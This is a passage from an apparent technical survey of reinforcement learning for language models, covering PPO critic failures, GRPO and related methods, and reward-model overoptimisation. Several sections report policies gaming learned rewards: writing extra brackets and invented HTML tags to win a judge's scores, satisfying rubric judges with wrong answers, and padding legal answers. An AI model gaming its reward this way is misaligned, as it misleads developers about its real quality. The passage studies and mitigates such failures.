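| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's value before the token | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
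| Advantage with λ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Advantage with λ = 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

With λ at 0, a token's advantage is the change in the critic's value across that token. With λ at 1, it is the sum of the changes from that token onward, which equals the final reward minus the current value. If the critic gave 0.5 at every position and the final reward were 1, λ = 1 would give every token an advantage of 0.5, and λ = 0 would give all the credit to the last token. PPO can only distinguish an important step from the others if the critic's value changes there.

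### Collapse, then late recognition

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) studies models that write a long chain of thought (CoT) before they answer. With PPO's usual settings, accuracy fell as soon as training began, and responses became much shorter. The paper traces both changes to two biases in the critic.

The first came from the common practice of initialising the critic as a copy of a reward model, which had learned to score only finished responses. The critic therefore gave low scores to incomplete text, and its values rose as a response got longer, whatever the quality. Each rise counts as a positive TD error, and the advantage estimates for the earliest tokens include the most of these errors. Those inflated advantages pushed the model towards short responses.

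The second bias arose during training. The usual λ of 0.95 also applied to the critic's targets, so the final reward had a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, in the target for a token 100 places from the end, and about 5 × 10⁻²³ at 1,000 places. The critic therefore learned the values of early tokens almost entirely from other value estimates.

To remove the first bias, Yuan and colleagues trained the critic on responses from the unchanged starting model before training the policy, a step they call value pretraining. They set λ to 1 for the critic's targets to remove the second bias, and kept it below 1 for the policy's advantages. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 5.6% with ordinary PPO and 41.9% with both changes. It scored 29.4% when λ was also 1 for the policy. A little bootstrapping still helped the policy by reducing noise,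 even though bootstrapping had damaged the critic's targets.

With λ at 1, the target at every position in a response is the real outcome. Wang, Li and colleagues plotted the values of a critic trained this way in *SPPO* (April 2026). Its values for correct and incorrect responses separated only near the last tokens. In correct responses, the value rose just before the end, so the advantages vanished around the answer. In incorrect ones, the value didn't fall at the steps where the reasoning had gone wrong. They call this the tail effect. The plots alone don't prove that the critic was wrong, because the outcome may in fact be undecided until late. Testing that requires sampling repeated continuations from points within a response.

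### Value flattening

Li, Yan and colleagues made this comparison in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (September 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters, on mathematics problems with λ set to 1. They then took 64 responses, stopped each at 19 evenly spaced points, and generated 128 to 256 continuations from each point.

The measured chance of success often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring points in a response, while the critic's value hardly changed and sometimes moved the wrong way. Li and colleagues call this value flattening. As training went on, the critic's average value for each response became better at separating successful responses from failed ones, but its values varied less and less within a response.

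The same pattern appeared in FrozenLake, a grid maze where an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The return is 1 at the goal and 0 otherwise, so a cell's value is again a probability of success. In larger mazes trained with the same settings, the critic's value estimates were smoother across cells and less accurate, so flattening also occurs outside language. However, the experiment cannot separate the effect of more states from that of less data, because with fixed settings a larger maze probably leaves fewer independent outcomes for each cell.

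*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) had already found similar evidence by testing whether a PPO critic could identify the best of five possible next steps in a solution. The critic did little better than chance for most of training, and its errors grew as the reasoning went on. Yet it explained 70% to 90% of the variance in its targets, which would normally suggest a well-trained critic. A critic can explain that much variance by predicting which problems are hard, even if it cannot identify which steps help.

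*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked only whether the critic's value moved in the right direction between two points. The value did so 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. When the model falsely claimed in one response that x = 0 was the only solution, its measured chance of success fell by 0.99, but the critic's value rose by 0.04.

### Does the loss cause the flattening?

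Li and colleagues offer two explanations, and the first comes from the critic's loss. Take the four values from the table again, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with an outcome of 1. The average squared error is (0.64 + 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.04)/4 = 0.30. It splits exactly into two parts:

average squared error = (average value − outcome)² + variance of the values

0.30 = 0.25 + 0.05

The first part of the loss depends only on the average value, 0.5. The second part grows when the values at different positions differ, so the loss penalises variation within the response. A critic that gave 0.5 everywhere would have a loss of only 0.25.

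But this holds for one response, and the critic learns from many. Suppose a problem has a 50% chance of success. Halfway through, the model picks a good method or a bad one with equal probability, and its chance becomes 90% or 10%. A critic that learns at the start and at the halfway point has these average losses:

| Critic | Value at the start | Halfway, good method | Halfway, bad method | First part | Variance | Total loss |
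|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Accurate | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The accurate critic's variation adds 0.04 to its loss, but the first part of its loss is 0.12 lower. With unlimited data, the true values always minimise this loss. Responses that share a state can end differently, and the best prediction for that state is their average outcome. The penalty on variation therefore can't cause flattening by itself. Limited data and the way the network generalises must also contribute.

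The data are very limited. Many responses share a prompt, but they soon diverge, and a state 2,000 tokens into a response will usually never occur again. The critic sees one outcome for it. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, derived how much noise this adds. For a success-or-failure reward, the average squared size of the gradient at the critic's output layer is proportional to

(estimate − true value)² + true value × (1 − true value)

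If the true value is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.6, the squared error of the estimate is 0.01 and the variance of the outcome is 0.25, so 96% of the total is noise. Averaging over many independent responses would cancel the noise, but training on 4,000 positions in one response does not, because they all share the same outcome.

Li and colleagues' second explanation is that the critic generalises across neighbouring states. These states differ by only one token, so their features and gradients in the critic are similar. An update at one position therefore also moves the values of its neighbours, as the neural tangent kernel would predict. Thousands of similar updates then push the values across a whole stretch of text towards one outcome.

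Their fix, SP³O, tests both ideas. It trains the critic only at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through a response, with 95% added for long responses. The error in how values changed within a response fell by 36% at the first position, 11% at the second and 21% at the third. The model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.60 to 45.57. The gains were similar with four or eight positions but largely disappeared with 16 or 64.

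This result gives little support to the first explanation, because training at fewer positions doesn't weaken the penalty. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, for example, have a variance of 0.06, slightly more than the four values above. The result fits the second explanation better, but when Li and colleagues chose the three positions at random, the score was 36.59, below that of ordinary PPO. The smallest gap between three positions drawn uniformly from a 4,000-token response averages about 500 tokens, so random placement should also have avoided most of the redundant updates. The fix works, but neither explanation accounts for why the placement matters so much.

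### Can a critic judge in one pass?

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, propose a different cause, which is that judging whether a half-finished solution will succeed may require working out much of the rest, while an ordinary critic computes its estimate in a single pass through a fixed set of layers. They trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on real outcomes from a frozen policy. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied sharply between random seeds. Because the policy never changed and the targets contained no estimates, neither a moving target nor bootstrapping can explain the failure.

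They then let the critic write out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. This lowered the error at every critic size, and larger critics now did better. The reasoning critic picked the best of eight next steps 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the ordinary critic and 12.5% for chance. Training as a whole used about 2.1 times as much compute per iteration.

Value estimates may fail partly because the critic has too much to compute. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) gave the critic information that the policy couldn't see, such as a reference answer. This helped most on Sudoku, where an ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to tell whether a partly filled grid can still be completed. The solved grid follows from the puzzle, so in principle it adds no information, which suggests that the gain came from reducing the computation required. Computation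 can't be the only difficulty, though, because SP³O reduced the error of an ordinary one-pass critic by changing only where it was trained.

### What a poor critic costs

With λ at 1, errors in the critic do not bias the policy's update. The critic's value depends on the text before a token, so the same number is subtracted from the advantage of every token the model might choose there. Because the probabilities of those tokens add up to 1, the effects of that number cancel out on average. Venkatraman and colleagues note that a poor critic then only makes the updates noisier. With λ below 1, the advantage also includes the critic's later estimates, and their errors can bias it.

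The cancellation holds only on average over many samples. In a finite batch, a flat critic gives nearly the same credit to every token in a response, including the tokens in the step that ruined it. The critic, a second language model, then adds little beyond what a single number for the whole response could provide.

### Dropping the critic

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses such a number. It generates a group of responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

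advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each token then gets an advantage of 1.73 in a correct response and −0.58 in a wrong one. GRPO became popular after DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes critic-free methods as the default for language models.

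GRPO avoids the critic's memory use and errors, but it doesn't assign credit to individual steps. If a response contains a mistake and then corrects it, GRPO reinforces the mistake along with the correction. A wrong final step lowers the probability of all the correct steps before it. Over many responses these effects partly cancel, since good steps appear more often in successful responses, but this takes a lot of samples. GRPO also gets no training signal from a group in which every response receives the same reward, and it can't process a group until the slowest response is finished.

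A critic can provide a similar number from a single response. *SPPO* uses a critic only to estimate the chance of solving the prompt, then gives every token the outcome minus that estimate. This task is easier for the critic, and one with 1.5 billion parameters was enough to train a model with seven billion. Training reached GRPO's best performance 5.9 times as fast. Like GRPO, *SPPO* does not assign separate credit to individual steps.

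### Getting credit for steps back

VinePPO replaces the critic's estimate with the average result of nine extra continuations, which the current model generates at each reasoning step of a training response. With only nine samples, the estimate has a standard error of 0.17 when the true value is 0.5, but it has no systematic bias. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that it identified the best next step far more reliably than the critic did. Each iteration took up to twice as long as with PPO for a model with 7 billion parameters, and up to five times as long for one with 1.1 billion. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in 1.5 times less total time for the larger model and 3 times less for the smaller one, because it needed 2.8 and 9 times fewer training steps, respectively. The computation required grows with the number of reasoning steps and the length of each continuation, so it would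 be much greater for responses of tens of thousands of tokens.

TPPO, the value-tracking method, keeps the critic but changes what it outputs. It uses the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. By Bayes' rule, each new token multiplies the odds by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(token | success) / P(token | failure)

If the value is 0.5, the odds are 1. A token three times as likely in successful continuations as in failed ones multiplies the odds by 3, raising the value to 0.75. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, so the TPPO critic outputs one change in log-odds per token and adds the changes up, though it still learns only from final outcomes.

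With the policy held fixed, the new critic got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss. This difference is small, but the trained models improved by 7.0 and 8.4 points on average. During full training, the difference in directional accuracy was larger, at 3.9 to 6.8 points over the last four checkpoints, and the new critic's values were also closer to the measured ones overall. Better tracking of individual steps may therefore explain only part of the gain.

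The table gives average scores on mathematics benchmarks. The tests and training data differ between repairs, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Repair | Starting model | Ordinary PPO | GRPO | Repaired critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or four spaced positions (SP³O) | Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| Three or four spaced positions (SP³O) | Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
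| Value tracking (TPPO) | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| Value tracking (TPPO) | Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 |
| One value per prompt (SPPO) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 48.1 |
| One value per prompt (SPPO) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.4 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

Ordinary PPO beat GRPO in only one of the six rows, and every repaired critic beat both. However, SPPO achieved its better results without assigning credit to individual steps, so a repaired critic's higher score doesn't by itself show that it estimates the value of each step accurately.

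Some PPO failures have simpler causes. For example, a critic with an ordinary output layer can predict a chance of success above 1 or below 0. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) found that keeping the critic's predictions within the range of possible rewards made an unstable run stable. With this and other changes, training with a critic and one response per prompt matched or beat a group method that used 16 responses per prompt.

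Value estimates also depend on which responses the critic is trained on. Engineers sometimes discard responses that hit the length limit, because their rewards are noisy. When Zhou and colleagues discarded them from both the policy's and the critic's training on coding problems, the share of unfinished responses climbed towards 100%. The critic had learned the average reward of finished responses, so the policy improved that average instead of the overall reward. By that measure, a model that finishes 10% of its responses and gets 90% of those right scores higher than one that finishes everything and gets 60% right. Keeping the unfinished responses in the critic's data largely prevented this. Some instability remained until the researchers also gave less weight to prompts with highly variable rewards and trained the critic on smaller batches.

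### When a critic is worth its cost

In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They varied the batch size, the number of responses used for each update. A larger batch averages out noise but not bias, so it should help GRPO more than it helps a version of PPO that relies heavily on its critic.

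On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16. With batches of 1,024 or more, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. For agents trained to type commands into a computer terminal, over as many as 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied only at 2,048. PPO with a batch of 128 did as well as GRPO with 512, and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At the largest batch size, GRPO reached the same score as PPO with 18% to 29% less computation.

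Simulated control tasks gave a cleaner test of the effect of length. In a pendulum swing-up task, the batch size at which GRPO overtook a heavily bootstrapped PPO rose from 4 for runs of 5 steps to 256 for 25 steps and 65,536 for 200 steps. So critics help most on long tasks where it is hard to collect many runs. But the critics in this study received information hidden from the policy, such as reference solutions or the tests that graded the agent's work, and critics without it might not have done as well.

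## Why does optimising a learned reward eventually stop helping?

Developers use learned reward models for tasks like summarisation and medical advice because nobody has a program that recognises a good summary or sound advice. When a policy is trained to maximise the reward model's score, the quality of its outputs often improves at first, then levels off or falls while the score keeps rising.

### From comparisons to a score

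People find it easier to choose the better of two responses than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual way to turn such choices into scores, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of someone preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

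P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises a response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. To build a reward model, engineers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that outputs a single score. They adjust the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is −log P(the recorded choice), which is 0.05 if the preferred response leads by 3 and 3.05 if it trails by 3.

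Only differences between scores affect this loss, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the loss. The compared responses usually came from the language model before reinforcement learning, and the comparisons provide little information about responses unlike them.

### How a KL penalty reweights the starting policy

In the next stage, the policy trains to maximise the reward model's score minus β times its KL divergence from the starting policy. The best policy has the same form as in offline learning with a KL penalty, with the reward r in place of the Q-value:

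π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response and π₀ is the starting policy. Suppose there are only three possible responses. The plain one has a gold reward of 0, the better one 1 and the flawed one −2. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the flawed response 3. Lowering β then has this effect:

| β | Plain | Better | Flawed | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward | KL divergence |
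|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 35.2% | 63.6% | 1.2% | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 15.2% | 74.6% | 10.2% | 1.05 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 0.3% | 11.8% | 87.9% | 2.75 | −1.64 | 5.80 |

With β at 1, training mostly moves probability from the plain response to the better one, so both rewards rise. With β at 0.25, the formula multiplies the better response's probability by e⁴, or about 55, and the flawed one's by e¹², or about 163,000, before rescaling. The proxy reward rises further, but the gold reward falls far below its starting value.

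The multiplier depends only on the score, but rare responses are more dangerous for two reasons. First, training is less likely to correct their errors. 300 comparisons contain 600 responses, and there is a 55% chance that none of them is the flawed one. Second, a rare response's probability can increase by a larger factor. A response that starts at 50% can at most double its probability, while the flawed response becomes almost 900 times as likely. The concentrability coefficient measures this same ratio.

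The reward model's scores are too high by only 0.005 on average over the starting policy's responses. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a small prediction error on the starting distribution does not guarantee a good policy, because the exponential can amplify mild errors where the reward is high. In its analysis, lowering β lets the policy gain more from a good reward model but also makes an accurate enough model harder to learn.

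### Measuring the rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect. Asking people to judge enough responses would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of the pairs to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then optimise a policy against a proxy and measure the gold score at every stage.

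They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the language model. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000. (Logarithms here are natural.) The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's average score set to 0, simple curves fitted the gold scores well. The constants a and b differ between the two methods, and the positions of the peaks follow from setting each curve's slope to zero:

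| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(a − b d) | d(a − b log d) |
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Height of the peak | a²/(4b) | b · e^(a/b − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times that at the peak | 7.4 times that at the peak |

For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.25, best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 responses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

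Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold scores of policies optimised against them peaked later and higher. A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. Gold scores for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though the larger policy started with a better score and gained less.

The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" shows how the selected answer changes as the number of responses grows. Among ten responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). Among 100, it was a description of a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). Among 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer, a sponge. The gold model therefore makes mistakes too, and these experiments measure only the gap between the two models, not any gap between the gold model and what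 people want.

### Why noise alone cannot explain the fall

Suppose that the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed with mean 0. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold score for a response with a given proxy score is then

proxy score × (variance of gold) / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy score is real. The other half comes from selecting errors that happen to be positive, like the upward bias from taking a maximum in Q-learning. The gold score still rises whenever the proxy score does, so this kind of noise can make progress slower than it looks but can't reverse it.

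The true score can fall only if it stops rising with the proxy score when the proxy score is high. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to give them higher scores. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, even though the extra length no longer improves them. Gao and colleagues expect such failures outside the training distribution to explain most of the decline.

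### How much does more preference data help?

More data gave better gold scores, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. In their model, the gold rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of these responses suits any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain over the starting policy is limited by

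gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain in two ways, and the smaller bound applies. The first uses only K. The starting policy's choices don't depend on the rewards, so the rewards it collects have the original normal distribution. A standard inequality from information theory shows that a policy within KL divergence K of the starting policy can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. The value of t that minimises this bound gives σ√(2K), so K must quadruple to double the bound.

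The second bound uses only the number of comparisons, M. The comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about the rest, whose expected reward is the average. About 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt. Even a policy that knew their exact rewards could do no better than pick the best of them, and the expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N), which grows slowly with N. Q-learning's overestimates grew slowly with the number of actions for the same reason, but here the maximum is taken over true rewards rather than noisy estimates.

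Aouad and colleagues also proved that a policy can come close to this limit by using comparisons of every pair among about √(2M) responses. With 300,000 comparisons, this ranks 774 responses completely, and the policy can then choose the best suitable one. The logarithm of √M is half that of M, so when K does not restrict the gain and the numbers are large, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. The gain grows at the same rate when the labels are noisy.

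The theorem explains why the gold reward stops rising, but not why it then falls. The proxy score in its proof is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data, so optimising it harder never lowers the expected gold reward. A trained network has no such guarantee for responses unlike those it was trained on, and optimising its score can lower the gold reward.

### Testing the law

A gold model with 70 billion parameters compared 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then had each proxy choose among n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

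For the smallest proxy, the proposed law, a curve of the form a + b√(log M), explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish between the two. A curve in √M explained 80.3%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, √(log M) fitted better than log M in the tests. When noise changed a third of the labels, the law still explained 95% to 96% of the variance, although log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. The evidence for some kind of logarithmic growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root.

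Under either form, adding data soon brings small returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons is a 500-fold increase, but √(log M) rises only from 2.53 to 3.55. A gain exactly proportional to √(log M) would grow by 40%. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the measured percentage can differ. Whatever the constant, improving by the same absolute amount again would require about 1.2 billion comparisons, 4,000 times as many as in the experiment's largest dataset.

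The law also suggests a KL budget of about log(pM), so 500 times as much data would justify raising the budget by only log 500, or 6.2. The experiment tested how the peak gain grows with M but did not test whether this budget is right. Developers also cannot measure p directly.

A gold model supplied all the preferences, and people may be less consistent in ways that random label noise does not imitate. Aouad and colleagues also did not train any policy by reinforcement learning. They tested only best-of-n and the exponential reweighting formula, both applied to the same fixed sets of responses. Neither method can produce a response the starting policy did not generate, whereas a trained policy can move to text the starting policy would almost never write.

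### Rising scores and falling quality in 2026

Experiments that trained policies found the same divergence with several kinds of reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) used a proxy learned from preferences. On AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday instructions, the gold model initially rated a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses above the reference responses 37.8% of the time. Training against the proxy reduced this to 26.9%. In a summarisation task, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses dropped towards 50%, which is chance level, as the policy moved away from its starting point.

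Some of the benefit of training can remain despite overoptimisation. In the same study, training a model of this size to summarise Reddit posts raised its win rate from 27.3% to 66.9%.

Developers also use general language models as judges. Such a judge is also a learned proxy, though not necessarily one trained on preferences about the task. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), a judge with 1.5 billion parameters scored solutions to school mathematics problems. Although the judge received the correct answer with each problem, the accuracy of a policy of the same size trained on the judge's scores fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. In runs with this judge, policies learned to write extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which led the judge to give high scores.

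Written criteria make a judge's task more precise, but they don't remove the problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. A judge model checked each response against a list of criteria written for that question. The researchers then measured what share of the criteria newly marked as satisfied since the previous checkpoint were unanimously rejected by three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. Many of the errors were simple, such as accepting a response that met only one of a criterion's two requirements.

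With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with this judge kept improving to the end, while the one trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. But evaluators that compared overall quality without the criteria still preferred the model from before training to the one trained with the stronger judge. The trained model's responses had become more complete, which the criteria rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant.

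A hand-written reward can fail in the same way. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used a program to score legal answers by their citations, legal jargon and length. During training, this score rose while accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 50% to 7.2%. The program rewarded extra length up to about 308 words, but the model could generate only 256 tokens per response. Its responses grew until they reached this limit, often leaving no room for the required answer at the end. The share with a readable answer fell from 90% to 11%. Of the roughly 35 answers that were still readable, 66% were correct, so the model had not clearly become worse at law. The program measured its three features correctly, but they were the wrong features to reward, so more data or a larger reward model would not have helped.

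### Ensembles of reward models

One remedy is to train several reward models and lower the reward where they disagree, as with ensembles of critics. Coste and colleagues reported in 2024 that this reduced overoptimisation in experiments with a gold model, but Eisenstein and colleagues found the same year that policies still exploited errors shared by every model in the ensemble.

Ono and colleagues compared a single reward model with an ensemble of three smaller ones that had a similar total size. The table shows how often, in per cent, the gold model preferred the policy's response to the reference response:

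| Task and policy | Before training | One reward model | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 |

On AlpacaFarm, the ensemble prevented the damage, but the policies ended up performing about as well as they had at the start. On summaries, the ensemble did worse than a single model every time. Smaller members may be less accurate, but using larger ones did not improve the result for Pythia 1B. Four of the six ensemble results come from a single run, so the exact differences are uncertain.

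Ono and colleagues' own method needs only one reward model. As in GRPO, the sign of a response's advantage depends on whether it scores above its group's average. For each response, the method calculates the smallest change to the reward model's last layer that would flip that sign. It gives less weight to responses where a small change is enough, and can reverse the update for the least certain ones. This raised the win rate to 48.6% in the fifth row of the table and to 60.0% in the first. The researchers chose every method's settings by gold win rate, which a developer with only a proxy cannot measure.

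### KL budgets

A KL budget limits how far the policy can move towards responses that the reward model overrates. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The policy settled at a smaller KL divergence, but its gold score at any given divergence was no better. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

The results of Ackermann and colleagues show when a penalty is worth having. They trained two models on the school mathematics problems, either with the language-model judge or with a program that compared the final answer with the correct one. The figures are accuracy in per cent:

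| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

The bigger model's performance with the judge collapsed without the KL penalty but improved greatly when the penalty was added. With the program, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight points because it limited useful changes as well as harmful ones.

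The gradient penalty in the last column steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a tiny change in the policy would change the score a lot. It does not limit the distance from the starting policy. Ackermann and colleagues argue that overrated responses often form such peaks, since small changes to a response should rarely alter its true quality much. The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty in all four rows. It would not help if the reward model overrated a broad range of similar responses, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could then encourage overoptimisation.

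Choosing the size of a KL budget is also difficult. In one of Ono and colleagues' summarisation runs, the gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100, whereas the formula log(pM) gives less than 15 even for two million comparisons. The two figures may be compatible, because reinforcement learning also changes a policy in many ways unrelated to the reward, and these changes add to the divergence. Gao and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement. A budget that suits one method may therefore not suit another.

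### Refreshing the reward model

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the trained policy's own responses, retrain the reward model on them and continue optimising the policy. If the policy has learned to produce the flawed response 88% of the time, people will see that response in almost every pair, and retraining on their comparisons will correct its score.

Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same, the final gold score is

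d(a − b log d + b log k)

This formula makes the peak k times as high and k times as far away. They noted that this could hold only up to some number of rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy, with a gold reward model in place of human judges. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. When they retrained the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original version each time, the gold score stayed positive even at large divergences. Most methods improved little after the third round, and slight overoptimisation remained in every version. Averaging the reward models from different rounds worked no better than using the latest one, although ensembles improved considerably when the individual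 models were larger.

Restarting the policy mattered because policies that carried on from the previous round, as Gao and colleagues' formula assumes, had often already overoptimised, and a better reward model did not repair them. In one such version, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The formula's prediction therefore depends on stopping each round before the policy overoptimises.

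*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) updates the reward model without new human judgements, which are expensive to collect. The reward model also receives the policy's internal activations, which change as the policy learns. After each policy update, the method retrains a small part of the reward model on pairs of responses that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, this raised the win rate by 5.2% to 8.0% over the same algorithm with a fixed reward model. The procedure can help the reward model keep up with a changing policy. But if the reward model gives its highest score to a bad response, the procedure labels that response as the winner, and only outside information can correct the error.

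### Replacing the learned reward with an exact check

In Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiment, replacing the judge with a program that compared final answers made the largest difference. Without any penalty, the larger model reached 72.9% with the program and 1.9% with the judge. Adding brackets or HTML tags to a wrong answer can't make it pass the program's check. For the same reason, some developers have dropped the KL penalty when they train with such checks.

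This remedy applies only to tasks whose answers a program can verify, which excludes most of the medical and scientific questions that Mahmoud and colleagues studied. Even then, as the legal example shows, the program has to check the result people want rather than features that usually accompany it.

Even when answers are checked correctly, the average reward can hide uneven progress. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics problems, using a program to check the answers and no penalty. They grouped the problems by how well the model did on similar ones before training. On the hardest group, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Over the same two periods, accuracy on the easiest group rose from 83.0% to 87.0% and then to 87.9%. With the gradient penalty, accuracy on the hardest group reached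 16.2%.

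## Can an unreliable reward or value function be detected in advance?

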